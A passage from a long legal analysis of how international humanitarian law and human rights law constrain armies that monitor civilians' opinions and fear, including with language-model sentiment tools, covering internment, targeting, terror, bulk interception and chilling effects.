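Better models still make such laws more dangerous. At the Russian analyst's pace of about 140 items a day, 100 employees would need almost two years to read one post from each of 6 million accounts. A language model could read them far faster and would recognise irony and indirect criticism that keyword searches miss. Most of the leaked censorship files date from before such models were widely available, so the centre's failures in 2022 are weak evidence of what Russia can do now. PAUK was to use Llama 2, a 2023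 model, and anyone can now download much stronger ones.

Monitoring can also lead to harm without a ban on criticism. In the West Bank, Israel can hold people without charge, so it doesn't have to show that an angry message broke any law. In all these cases, someone with the power to punish people for their opinions also received information about individuals. By contrast, no arrests have been traced to Russia's secret polls, though they operate under the same government and laws. This is possibly because the pollsters give percentages to the president rather than names to prosecutors.

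## What does the law of armed conflict allow?

International humanitarian law allows an army to collect information about what civilians think and how afraid they are. It forbids the army to attack civilians for their opinions or to use violence mainly to spread fear among them. It allows detention without trial only when a particular person poses a serious threat to security.

Most of the relevant rules are in three treaties. The Hague Regulations of 1907 govern how armies fight and occupy territory. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which binds every state, protects civilians whom an enemy state controls. Additional Protocol I of 1977 contains the detailed rules on attacks. By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by it, according to *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The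 ICRC promotes these treaties and publishes influential interpretations of them. The United States, Israel, Iran and Myanmar have not ratified the Protocol, but many of its rules bind them as customary law, which consists of practices that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to.

### Collecting the data

No treaty contains a general ban on gathering intelligence in war. The Hague Regulations expressly permit the measures an army needs to learn about the enemy and the country. Additional Protocol I leaves the older rules on espionage in place and deals mainly with what happens to captured spies. A soldier who gathers information behind enemy lines in uniform is not a spy, but one caught doing so in disguise loses the right to prisoner-of-war status.

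A general ban on monitoring civilians would also make other rules harder to follow. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires anyone who plans an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call the attack off if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Both duties require information about the people nearby.

Article 57 also requires armies to take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout their military operations, not only during attacks. On a broad reading, this limits how an army collects and stores data that could endanger people. Argren observes in *What militaries need to know about data protection* that systems for processing personal data have dramatically increased the capacity to identify and even locate people automatically. A leak of such data can therefore lead to deaths.

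On a narrow reading, the duty of constant care covers only the dangers of the fighting. The article that contains it is titled "Precautions in attack" and belongs to a part of the Protocol on protecting civilians from the effects of hostilities. The narrow reading seems closer to what the drafters intended, so the duty is a weak basis for objecting to a loss of privacy. But if residents have criticised an armed group, the duty plausibly forbids an army to leave a list of their names where that group can find it.

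Article 57 can also support an argument for learning more about civilians, as can the political declaration on explosive weapons. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis report that 88 states had endorsed the declaration by October 2025. These states undertook to collect and publish data on deaths, damaged infrastructure and disrupted services, broken down by age, gender and disability where possible. The declaration is not legally binding, and these data do not cover what civilians think of an army.

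The commander who ordered night raids would therefore struggle to justify intercepting every call in the town as a precaution. Knowing who is angry does not help to verify a target. Evidence that residents near last week's raids are frightened might help the commander choose a less harmful method, but a figure for the level of fear in each district would be enough for that.

The information also has to be reliable. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the duties of care and verification assume an attacker can foresee how a system will perform where it is used. Data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. A commander who relied on software that nobody had tested in the southern district's dialect would find it hard to claim to have made every feasible check.

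### Collecting under occupation

The rules are stricter under occupation, because the army has power over the people it monitors. Article 27 of the Fourth Geneva Convention requires an occupier to respect their persons, honour, family rights, religious practices and customs. It also lets the occupier take measures of control and security that the war makes necessary, and an army could argue that monitoring is one of these. But EJIL:Talk!'s *GC IV* concludes that the drafters clearly intended the article's safeguards to guide security measures too.

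How far this limits monitoring depends on what respect for a person means. ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, summarises an analysis of routine information-gathering on civilians, such as daily stops, photographs and questions about family and political activity. A broad reading of the phrase covers private life in general, but even a narrow reading protects a person's moral integrity and ability to lead an ordinary social and family life. According to the analysis, a blanket appeal to security does not justify such practices on either reading.

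Analysing public posts to estimate a town's mood would probably be compatible with the narrow reading. Storing everyone's calls is harder to defend even under that reading, because people who know an army keeps their conversations may stop talking freely to their relatives.

Article 31 of the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupier from coercing civilians physically or morally, particularly to get information. Using a secret from an intercepted call to blackmail someone into becoming an informer clearly violates it. Forcing a traveller to unlock a phone at a checkpoint may also violate it, although the army could call this a security search. Secret interception doesn't force the speaker to say anything, so an army could record and store millions of calls without violating Article 31, as long as nobody used the recordings to coerce people.

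The Convention also forbids pillage, but it is unsettled whether copying someone's data can count as pillage, because the person still has the data. After five years of research and consultations, described in Henckaerts's *Protecting civilians in good faith* (2025), the ICRC addressed this question in a new commentary on the Convention. The commentary does treat data as property that an occupier may not destroy unless military operations make this absolutely necessary. Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC's GC IV 2025 Commentary* calls that conclusion reasonable but a bit premature, given how little states have done or said on the question.

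### Detaining someone because of it

An occupier may intern civilians (hold them without trial) only for "imperative reasons of security". On its own territory, a state may intern enemy civilians only if its security makes this absolutely necessary. According to EJIL:Talk!, internment should be exceptional in both settings. People interned under occupation have a right of appeal, and a competent body should review their cases regularly, if possible every six months.

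Hostility to an occupier is not sufficient reason to intern someone. In the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that a state may not intern people merely because they are nationals of the enemy or aligned with it. The state must have good reason to think that a particular person's activities, knowledge or qualifications make them a real threat. An angry message about night raids shows at most that its sender is aligned with the enemy.

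Internment is meant to prevent violence, so an army need not wait for a crime before interning someone. The tribunal accepted that states have considerable discretion. A message threatening to stab a soldier could justify internment if other evidence, such as the purchase of a weapon, made the threat credible.

The list in the earlier example, on which only about 4% of people were planning violence, would not meet this standard. The law requires a reason for interning each person, so the fact that some people on the list are dangerous does not justify interning everyone on it. A monthly arrest quota has the same defect, because it fixes the number of arrests before there is a reason for each one.

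Procedure matters as much as the legal standard for detention. Israel reviews its administrative detentions, but the reviews offer little protection while the evidence stays secret. Israel disputes that the Fourth Geneva Convention formally applies to the West Bank, though it says it follows the Convention's humanitarian provisions. The International Court of Justice rejected Israel's legal position in 2004 and 2024.

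An occupier can also put people on trial. The Convention lets it pass laws that are essential to its security, and a ban on sending troop positions to the enemy would easily qualify. A ban on "discrediting" the occupying army is much harder to justify, because residents owe the occupier no allegiance.

Article 70 more specifically forbids an occupier from arresting or prosecuting people for opinions they expressed before the occupation began. The Crimean cases about posts from before 2014 appear to violate this rule. Russia's view that Crimea is its own territory does not change this, because under Article 47 residents keep the Convention's protection even after annexation.

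Article 33 forbids collective penalties, all measures of intimidation, and punishing anyone for an offence that person did not commit. If soldiers impose a curfew on a village because 60% of its posts are hostile, they are punishing people for their neighbours' opinions. An army might call the curfew a security measure, and the same curfew could be lawful during a search for a gunman. The reason for the curfew and its length would help show whether it was a security measure or a punishment. Raids meant to intimidate a town are harder to defend, because Article 33 forbids intimidation itself.

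The ICRC's new commentary includes some data safeguards, but they cover few of the people an army monitors. According to Just Security, one passage says that any collection of internees' biometric data must be proportionate to a legitimate purpose and well protected. Another recommends data minimisation, or collecting no more than necessary, for the official bureaux that pass on information about detained civilians. Neither passage addresses intelligence archives on people who are not detained.

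### Attacking someone because of it

The principle of distinction requires armies to tell civilians from combatants and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they directly participate in hostilities. Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, soldiers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one.

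The treaties do not define direct participation. In its guidance on the subject, the ICRC proposes three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

- **Harm:** the act is likely to damage an army's operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
- **Direct causation:** the act causes the harm in one step, or is an integral part of a specific operation that does.
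- **Belligerent nexus:** the purpose of the act is to support one side in the conflict by harming the other.

Three people whom a monitoring program might flag show how the test works:

| What the person does | Harm | Direct causation | Belligerent nexus | Loses protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts praise for an armed group | No | No | Not from praise alone | No |
| Urges others to join the fight | Possible later | Usually not | Often | Usually not |
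| Sends troop positions to fighters preparing an attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, while doing so |

The ICRC classifies political propaganda as indirect participation in hostilities, so a person who praises an armed group remains a civilian, even if they produce propaganda full-time. Médecins Sans Frontières' Guide to Humanitarian Law also states that accusations of supporting an armed group do not remove a civilian's protection.

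Sentiment is also the wrong thing to measure, because belligerent nexus depends on what an act is designed to do, not on how the person feels. The experts the ICRC consulted agreed almost unanimously that soldiers cannot reliably determine a civilian's motives during an operation. Even a perfectly accurate anger score would not show whether someone is directly participating in hostilities, since a person can hate an army without doing anything to harm it, and a paid informant who feels no anger can be directly participating.

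Urging others to fight is harder to classify. The ICRC treats general recruitment as indirect participation in hostilities because the recruits have to decide and act before anyone is harmed. But recruiting people for a particular planned attack can be part of that attack. A call to "join the resistance" is general recruitment, while "bring your rifle to the bridge at six, the convoy is coming" would probably count as part of an attack.

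Some authority supports a harsher view of incitement. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia for the Yugoslavia tribunal thought a broadcaster inciting crimes, as a radio station did during the Rwandan genocide, could be a legitimate target. The committee distinguished this from propaganda that merely builds support for a war. Its view concerned media facilities, so it gives little support for attacking a person who posts slogans.

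A person who sends troop positions can lawfully become a target. The ICRC's experts discussed a woman who repeatedly looked into a building where soldiers had taken cover, and who signalled their position to the attackers. They judged her conduct by how important the information was to the attack. A text message can convey the same information.

Many people who send messages about soldiers aren't helping anyone attack them. "They're at the bridge again, take the other road" may be advice to a cousin on the way to work. Suppose residents send 50,000 messages a day that mention soldiers, and 50 of them give positions to fighters preparing an attack. A program that catches 90% of the 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 45 messages correctly and about 500 wrongly. Only about one flag in twelve would be right, so a flag alone would leave far too much doubt to justify attacking the sender.

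On the ICRC's reading, civilians regain protection from attack when each hostile act ends. Sending a message takes seconds, so by the time software has flagged it and an analyst has read it, the sender may no longer be a lawful target. The army can still arrest and prosecute the sender, because civilians have no right to participate directly in hostilities and may be punished for doing so, according to ICRC teaching material.

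The guidance treats members of an organised armed group differently. They lose protection for as long as they have a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting role that includes direct participation in hostilities. A scout who locates targets for a group every week may have such a function, but propagandists, recruiters and financiers normally do not. The ICRC also rules out identifying members by error-prone criteria such as family ties or abstract affiliation, which is a serious objection to any program that infers membership mainly from someone's contacts.

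### Who disagrees with the ICRC

The guidance is not binding, and some states have objected to it. Krebsbach's *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017) contrasts it with the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, which considers all the circumstances instead of applying three fixed conditions. The US approach can cover acts that contribute substantially to an enemy's ability to fight, even if they cause harm only indirectly. The manual also rejects the idea that people who attack repeatedly regain protection after each attack.

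Israel's Supreme Court took a partly similar view in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. It treated a fighter's rest between attacks as preparation for the next one. It also held that people who gather intelligence on the army are directly participating in hostilities, which could include someone collecting less urgent information than the ICRC's test requires.

The practical case for this view is that a man who helps ambush a patrol every night is safe from attack at noon, an advantage that soldiers do not have. The ICRC accepts that its rule makes it harder for armies to respond, but answers that even repeated participation does not allow a reliable prediction of what a civilian will do next. It warns that basing attacks on predicted intentions would lead to mistakes. That warning still holds because people planning violence are still rare, even though models have become much better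 since the ICRC published the guidance in 2009.

No mainstream reading of the law permits attacking someone for an opinion, so the disagreement makes little difference to a person who posts praise. The US manual does not count sympathy or moral support as direct participation, and the Israeli court said the same of distributing propaganda.

States also differ over how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status. The United Kingdom declared when it joined the Protocol that the rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment. The US manual long denied that customary law contained such a presumption, but a 2023 revision instructs forces to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The ICRC says the necessary certainty depends on the intelligence available, the urgency and the harm that a mistake would cause, and it gives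 no percentage.

An army cannot easily excuse a hasty check by citing the speed of its own software. Human Rights Watch argues that a party that chooses a faster method of warfare may not skip precautions because of the resulting time pressure. If a program nominates hundreds of people a day as targets, commanders can assign more analysts or approve fewer attacks.

### Attacking a hostile village

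The law also forbids an army to treat a village marked red as a target. Under Article 50, a population remains civilian even if some of its members are not civilians. Article 51 forbids bombarding separate military objectives in a village as though they were one. Article 52 requires soldiers to presume that a house is in civilian use if they are unsure.

These rules would have forbidden some of the attacks on villages that the US rules of engagement allowed in Vietnam. Giving insurgents food is only indirect participation in hostilities. Passing on intelligence can be direct participation, but only the people who do it lose their protection from attack.

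Hostile civilians also count fully when an army weighs the expected harm of an attack on a military target. Article 51 prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If an air strike on a weapons store would probably kill ten residents, the army must give their deaths the same weight whether they support it or oppose it.

### Measuring fear

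Article 51 prohibits violence and threats of violence whose "primary purpose" is to spread terror among civilians. Measuring fear is not violence or a threat, so an army may count posts that express fear or run a survey. Finding that a district is terrified does not prove a violation, since lawful attacks nearby often terrify people too.

A fear map becomes legally important when it influences what soldiers do. If a commander chose targets because earlier strikes on similar buildings had produced the most frightened posts, records of those choices would be strong evidence of a purpose to spread terror. When the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, it held that prosecutors must prove this purpose but need not prove that civilians were terrorised. Records of how a commander used the map could therefore matter more in court than the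 level of fear it showed.

The word "primary" lets an army argue that it destroyed a building for its military value and merely welcomed the effect on morale. This defence works only if the building was a military objective. Under Article 52, the building must make an effective contribution to military action, and its destruction must offer a definite military advantage. Making residents anxious enough to pressure their leaders would not meet the first requirement. The Israeli strikes on "power targets" that intelligence analysts described to journalists would be unlawful on this ground if the buildings had no military use, whatever the primary purpose of the strikes.

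Article 51 does not prohibit propaganda that frightens people without threatening violence. The Protocol also permits ruses such as misinformation, although it defines these as ways to mislead an adversary, not the adversary's civilians. Honest warnings can also frighten civilians, but Article 57 requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it.

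The leaflet from Vietnam was different because it told villagers that supporting the Viet Cong would get their village bombed. The army could have argued that it meant to end that support rather than to spread terror. But the threat worked only by frightening people, and it covered kinds of support for which civilians do not lose their protection from attack. Using software to test hundreds of such messages and keep the ones that caused the most fear would make the army's argument even less convincing.

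An occupying army has less room to argue about its purpose, because the Fourth Geneva Convention bans intimidation whether or not the army uses violence.

### Is a sentiment tool a means of warfare?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state to determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. The state must do this when it studies, develops, buys or adopts one.

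A program that only estimates public mood would not normally qualify as a weapon requiring review, because it neither injures anyone nor helps direct an attack. Armies use weather forecasts and road maps without treating them as weapons. Requiring a review for every source of information would cover almost everything a headquarters uses.

The case for a weapons review is much stronger when the output helps to select targets. The Hamlet Evaluation System consisted of a set of questions and a computer, yet its scores influenced which places US aircraft bombed. A modern equivalent would be part of a method of warfare even though it contained no explosives. Human Rights Watch warns against treating AI as a single weapon that states can regulate in isolation, since military AI usually consists of several connected systems. It sees weapons reviews as one important way to learn how those systems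 behave.

The hardest case is a tool whose purpose changes after a state adopts it. Lawyers might reasonably decide that a map for investigating complaints needs no review. If officers later use the same map to plan air strikes, that is a new method of warfare even though the software is the same. The state should then review it, but the change may go unnoticed. A sensible army would therefore review any sentiment tool that could be connected to its targeting systems, even if Article 36 does not clearly require this.

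### Customary law and civil wars

Most of the rules on attacks bind all states as customary law, including those outside the Protocol. Israel's Supreme Court, for example, has accepted that the rule on direct participation is customary. The main exceptions concern doubt and the review of weapons:

| Rule | Main treaty source | Customary law? | In civil wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Protocol I, Articles 48 and 51 | Yes | Applies |
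| Presumption of civilian status | Protocol I, Article 50 | Widely accepted, with disputes over how much doubt is needed | Less settled |
| Constant care and precautions | Protocol I, Article 57 | Yes | Applies |
| Ban on spreading terror | Protocol I, Article 51 | Yes | Applies |
| Ban on collective punishment | Fourth Geneva Convention, Article 33 | Yes | Applies |
| Grounds for internment | Fourth Geneva Convention, Articles 42 and 78 | Binds all states by treaty | No equivalent treaty rule |
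| Review of new weapons | Protocol I, Article 36 | Disputed | No separate rule |

The ICRC's *Civilian person* defines a civilian in a civil war as anyone who belongs to neither the state's armed forces nor an organised armed group. Few rebels wear uniforms, so an army must rely more on intelligence about what people do, and it is more often in doubt about who is a civilian. International judges have applied the presumption of civilian status to civil wars in at least one case. Case Matrix Network, a legal database, quotes a trial chamber that cited Article 50 when considering who was a civilian.

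The rules on detention differ the most between wars among states and civil wars. The Fourth Geneva Convention's rules on occupation and internment protect people in the hands of a foreign state, so they do not cover a government that arrests its own citizens. The treaty rules for civil wars require humane treatment of detainees but do not specify when a government may detain someone for security reasons. *Legality and Limits of Security Detention in IHL* (2021) derives limits on such detention from court decisions, human rights law and ICRC policy. When Myanmar's military arrests someone over an online post, humanitarian law therefore forbids soldiers from torturing that person, but whether the arrest is lawful depends mainly on national and human rights law.

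## What does human rights law add?

Human rights law can forbid an army to collect information about what civilians think, even if nobody attacks, detains or threatens them because of it. It protects privacy, free expression and the freedom to hold opinions, and the law of armed conflict has few rules about these. The main treaty is the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant). The United States, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and Iran have joined it, but Myanmar has not. Most European states have also joined the European Convention on Human Rights, which people can enforce through a court in Strasbourg. The Convention stopped binding Russia on 16 September 2022.

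### Does it apply in war?

Human rights treaties continue to protect people during armed conflict and occupation, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024* (2024). Some questions fall only under humanitarian law, some only under human rights law, and some under both. In a second opinion, summarised by the United Nations (2025), the court confirmed that an occupier has duties under both bodies of law. It added that security is not a free-standing exception to humanitarian law, so a state that relies on security must name a specific rule that takes it into account.

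Both opinions are advisory and do not bind Israel, which disagrees with them and maintains that human rights law does not apply where humanitarian law does. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors compliance with the Covenant, criticises this position in its *Concluding observations on the fifth periodic report of Israel* (2022).

Israel's position is much more persuasive for killing and detention than for monitoring. States wrote humanitarian law for war, with detailed rules on killing and detention, and soldiers cannot follow every peacetime rule in a battle. For monitoring, the Hague Regulations permit intelligence-gathering but do not cover how much an army may collect about civilians, how long it may keep the data or who may read them, so hardly any rules would apply if human rights law did not.

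Some legal scholars have tried to combine the two bodies of law. In *The Rights to Privacy and Data Protection in Times of Armed Conflict* (2022), edited by Russell Buchan and Asaf Lubin, Eliza Watt argues that the duty of constant care should take into account the privacy of civilians who live under prolonged drone surveillance. As discussed earlier, that duty may cover only the dangers of the fighting, so the right to privacy is a firmer basis for objecting to surveillance.

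In 2022 the UN Human Rights Council asked its Advisory Committee to study new military technology. The resulting 2025 report includes security forces in the "military domain", so it is not limited to armies on a battlefield. India raised concerns about the study in its *Statement by India under Agenda Item 5* (Permanent Mission of India, Geneva, 2025).

At UN talks in June 2026, Privacy International argued in its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that human rights law covers the whole life cycle of AI, in war as well as peace. On that view, an army that trains a language model on intercepted calls has to justify the training even before anyone uses the model in an operation.

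### Does it apply abroad?

Under Article 2 of the Covenant, a state must protect the rights of everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads this to mean that a person must meet both conditions, which leaves out an Afghan villager whose calls American soldiers intercept. It has argued that the drafters voted to add the words about territory knowing that this would limit the treaty's reach. In 2006 the US government told the UN Human Rights Committee that the law of armed conflict governed what it did abroad.

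The International Court of Justice interpreted the drafting history differently in 2004. It concluded that the drafters wanted to stop people living abroad from claiming rights against their home state that only their country of residence could secure, and that they did not mean to free a state from its duties when it exercises power over people outside its territory. A strict territorial reading would also be odd because the Covenant protects the right to enter one's own country, which is most useful to people outside it.

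The American position has been contested inside the US government too. The State Department's *Memorandum Opinion on the Geographic Scope of the International Covenant* (2010) traces it to a brief oral answer that an official gave in 1995. Harold Koh, then the department's legal adviser, concluded in the memorandum that the position was not the best reading of the treaty. The government kept it anyway, which the UN Human Rights Committee regretted in its *Concluding observations on the fifth periodic report of the United States* (2023).

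Israel makes the same territorial argument. Its ambassador told the Committee in 2022 that the Covenant did not apply in the West Bank or Gaza, according to UN Geneva (2022). The argument is weakest in the West Bank, which Israel has controlled for decades and where it arrests residents under its own military orders.

The European Court of Human Rights has reached different conclusions about whether states have human rights jurisdiction over active combat. In 2021 it ruled that Russia had no jurisdiction over its military operations during the five days of fighting in Georgia in 2008, because nobody controls an area "in a context of chaos". In July 2025 it ruled that Russia did have jurisdiction over its attacks in Ukraine. Khachatryan (2025), in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, explains that the judges considered Russia's attacks from 2014 to 2022 too extensive and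 well planned to count as chaos. Russia therefore had authority over the people its attacks affected. Britain and France had urged the court to require control of territory or physical custody, and Britain warned that a broader test would expose battlefield decisions to unlimited review.

The European Court of Human Rights still followed its 2021 ruling in *Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025), a case about a Dutch photojournalist killed in 2008 when a missile hit the Georgian town of Gori. The Dutch government argued that there was no chaos where the missile was launched or where it landed. The Court rejected the complaint about the killing itself, though it found that Russia had failed to investigate it. It is hard to see why planning should matter for attacks in Ukraine if it doesn't for a guided missile in Georgia.

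None of these cases was about monitoring, so a 2023 ruling is more useful for people whom a state monitors from a distance. Joshua Wieder and Claudio Guarnieri lived outside the United Kingdom and complained that its intelligence agencies might have intercepted their messages. Britain argued that any harm to their privacy happened where they were. The judges disagreed, comparing the interception to a search of someone's home while they are abroad. Privacy International's *Judgment says that UK cannot digitally spy on people outside its borders* quotes their conclusion that the interference takes place where a state intercepts, searches, examines and uses the messages.

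A European army that sends recordings from a war zone to analysts at home would therefore probably have to respect the speakers' privacy under the Convention. It is less clear whether this duty applies if soldiers intercept and analyse the calls in a town that neither side controls. Strasbourg Observers (2023) criticises the judgment as "laconic and largely undertheorised". Germany's Constitutional Court had gone further in 2020, ruling that constitutional rights bind the country's foreign intelligence service even when it monitors foreigners abroad.

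### The tests for privacy and expression

Article 17 of the Covenant forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy and correspondence. Article 19 protects expression, and allows restrictions only if a law provides for them and they are necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. In practice, human rights bodies apply four similar tests to both articles:

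- **Legality:** a public law must authorise the measure clearly enough for people to foresee when the state may use it.
- **Legitimate aim:** the measure must serve a purpose such as national security, not merely protect officials from criticism.
- **Necessity:** the measure must help to achieve the aim, and no less intrusive measure would do the job.
- **Proportionality:** the benefit must justify the harm to everyone affected, including people whom nobody suspects of anything.

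Suppose the commander who ordered night raids wants to know how many people in each district are afraid of the soldiers. Protecting residents is a legitimate aim, but the other tests give different results for three ways of finding out:

| | District survey | Mass scraping of public posts | Bulk interception of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference with privacy | Slight, if people agree to answer and nobody records names | Moderate, and greater the longer the army keeps the posts | Severe |
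| Legality | Simple written rules may be enough | Needs public rules on collecting, searching and deleting | Needs detailed law and independent authorisation |
| Necessity | Usually met | Met only if a survey is impossible or too slow | Very hard to show |
| Proportionality | Usually met | Possible if the army keeps only district figures | Probably not met |

A random sample of 400 residents would usually estimate the share who are afraid to within about five percentage points. If interviewers can work safely, the commander can hardly claim to need to monitor everyone's calls. But a survey can still be unlawful. The interviewers in Vietnam who hid their purpose interfered with privacy more than they would have by disclosing it, because villagers had no chance to refuse.

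Public posts are less private than calls, but people who write for their neighbours do not expect an army to store years of their remarks. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that systematic collection of public information about a person can interfere with private life. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), Moscow police monitoring the internet found pictures on Telegram of a man protesting alone in the metro. They apparently used face recognition to identify him, then arrested him, and a Russian court fined him. The European Court found violations of his rights to privacy and free expression. An army that scrapes posts, calculates a sentiment figure for each district and deletes the text the same day would have a much better defence than one that keeps records of individual accounts.

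### Bulk interception

The leading judgment on bulk interception is the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021). The court allowed the practice because it accepted that bulk interception can help states discover unknown threats, but it required "end-to-end safeguards", meaning controls from collection to deletion. An independent body must authorise the operation at the start, and others must supervise it and later review it. The court found the British system inadequate partly because a government minister approved the warrants rather than an independent body.

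The court divided interception into four stages: collecting and initially storing messages, searching them, having analysts examine the results, and keeping or sharing what the analysts produce. UK Human Rights Blog's *UK’s Bulk interception of communications violated Articles 8 and 10* (2021) explains that the interference grows with each stage. The judges did not consider the initial collection especially serious, because most messages go no further.

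Sentiment analysis fits this scheme badly. An ordinary search might pick out 1,000 of a million calls because they involve a suspect's phone number. A language model that measures the public mood has to process what people said in all million calls and label each one, which analysts used to do for only a few people. People may never read most of the results, which reduces the harm, but the labels remain available to anyone who later searches for angry people. A court that took this seriously would require strict safeguards from the start.

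Governments have a stronger justification for intercepting calls to find a defined national security threat, such as a group planning bombings, than to measure public opinion. Reusing the same calls to measure sentiment is a different purpose and needs its own justification. Privacy International's *Blurring the Line* argues that military AI designed to spot suspicious behaviour cannot work without constantly monitoring whole populations, because it first has to learn what is normal. This is a fair description of systems that score every resident, but a tool that follows known suspects needs far less data.

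### Do people speak less when they know?

Monitoring that makes people afraid to speak interferes with freedom of expression as well as privacy, even if no one is punished. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) objects that scoring a whole population's posts draws police attention to viewpoints instead of actions, and warns that people will post fewer critical opinions. The article is advocacy and gives no figures, but several studies have tried to measure this effect.

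In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013, visits fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the method of calculation, and the long-term trend turned downwards. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in the United States and 40 other countries around the same date. Searches for terms that people thought could get them into trouble with the government fell, particularly when the terms were also personally embarrassing.

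These studies measured what people read and searched for, not what they said, and other events in 2013 might explain part of the change. Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) came closer to measuring speech. She showed 255 Americans a fictional Facebook post about air strikes on Islamic State and reminded a randomly chosen group that the government might be monitoring them. The reminder made people less willing to voice an opinion they thought most others rejected, but mainly if they considered surveillance justified. Participants only reported what they would do, so the experiment cannot show how many would have stayed silent.

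None of this research took place in a war zone. The effect could be much larger where soldiers arrest people for their posts, as the silence in Crimea suggests, or smaller where residents already assumed that someone was listening. Even if only a fifth of the hostile writers in a district stopped posting, measured hostility would fall from 60% to about 55%.

### The freedom to hold an opinion

Article 19 gives everyone the right to hold opinions "without interference". It allows some restrictions on expressing opinions but none on holding them. If inferring someone's opinion counts as interference, an army could not justify scoring people's anger on security grounds, even if the scoring were proportionate.

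Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer, argued in 2017 that freedom of thought includes the rights to keep one's thoughts private, not to have them manipulated and not to be punished for them. Evelyn Aswad, a law professor, argues from the Covenant's drafting history that freedom of opinion also protects people from having to reveal their views. The Human Rights Committee's General Comment 34 (2011), its main interpretation of Article 19, supports part of this argument by recognising a freedom not to express an opinion. A program that uses people's contacts to work out political views they have not expressed seems to defeat that freedom.

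The reply is that inference without penalty is not coercion. The person can go on thinking and saying the same things, and may never know about the label. Ordinary people, journalists and political scientists infer others' opinions all the time. If every inference by a state violated an absolute right, a mayor's office could not read residents' letters to find out whether they supported a new bridge.

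The reply is convincing when monitoring counts opinions people have openly expressed. It is weaker when monitoring infers opinions they have kept to themselves, and it fails once a penalty follows. The same General Comment forbids any impairment of a person's rights because of their "actual, perceived or supposed opinions". A calm resident whom software wrongly labels as angry therefore has as much protection as an angry one. In a place like the West Bank, where sources describe arrests that followed such labels, the army cannot argue that there is no penalty. Even where no arrests have followed, people who know that a list exists have reason to fear what will happen to them.

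### Detention and discrimination

Article 9 of the Covenant forbids arbitrary detention. The Human Rights Committee treats detention as arbitrary if it punishes people for legitimately expressing their opinions, and says governments should not ban criticism of institutions such as the army. Most of the reported Crimean penalties for "discrediting" Russian forces are hard to reconcile with these positions, whatever software the police used. Because Myanmar has not joined the Covenant, the case against its arrests for online posts rests on customary law, which is widely thought to forbid arbitrary detention too.

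Human rights law allows some detention without trial in war. As Khachatryan recounts, the European Court of Human Rights interprets the right to liberty in light of humanitarian law if the state asks it to. An internment that meets the conditions of the Geneva Conventions need not be arbitrary. The detainee must still have a real chance to challenge it. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Israel's use of secret evidence in counter-terrorism proceedings violated the right to a fair trial.

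The Covenant also forbids discrimination based on language, national origin and political opinion. An army may have good reason to monitor the population its enemy operates among, so choosing to monitor one group is not always discrimination. The monitoring becomes harder to defend if the software treats members of that group differently without good reason. In the earlier example, a program wrongly flagged 10% of non-hostile residents in the north but 30% in the south, only because of the southern dialect. If soldiers questioned everyone it flagged, non-hostile southerners would be three times as likely to be questioned as their northern counterparts. An army that knew about the problem could hardly call this difference in treatment objective or reasonable.

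The International Court of Justice has held that the treaty against racial discrimination also binds Israel where it exercises jurisdiction outside its territory. The UN Human Rights Committee, in its observations on the United States, linked ethnic profiling to the rights to privacy, liberty and freedom of movement as well as equality. In 2024, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had systematically targeted the Crimean Tatar ethnic minority, in violation of several rights. A system that treated speaking Crimean Tatar as a sign of disloyalty would repeat that discrimination even if it never recorded anyone's ethnicity.

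### Emergencies

In an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a state can "derogate" from some rights, including privacy and expression, which means suspending them or limiting them further than it normally could. It must proclaim the emergency, notify other states and do no more than the situation strictly requires. Its measures may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, language or religion, and the Human Rights Committee considers that no emergency can justify suspending freedom of opinion.

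States have used the power to derogate differently. When Israel joined the Covenant in 1991, it derogated only from the article on detention. It therefore cannot rely on that derogation to justify mass interception, although it denies that the Covenant applies to the West Bank at all. The UN Human Rights Committee has also objected to Israel's unending state of emergency. After the 2022 invasion, Ukraine gave notice that it was limiting rights including privacy and expression. Russia never derogated from the European Convention, so it remained fully bound until it ceased to be a party.

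### The right to a remedy

The Covenant requires states to give people whose rights they violate an effective remedy. Secret monitoring makes a remedy hard to get because the victims rarely know about it. The European court therefore sometimes allows people to complain about a surveillance law without proving that anyone intercepted their messages. This helps only if a court or other body will hear the complaint. Privacy International points out that Britain's surveillance tribunal refused to investigate Wieder's and Guarnieri's complaints because they lived abroad.

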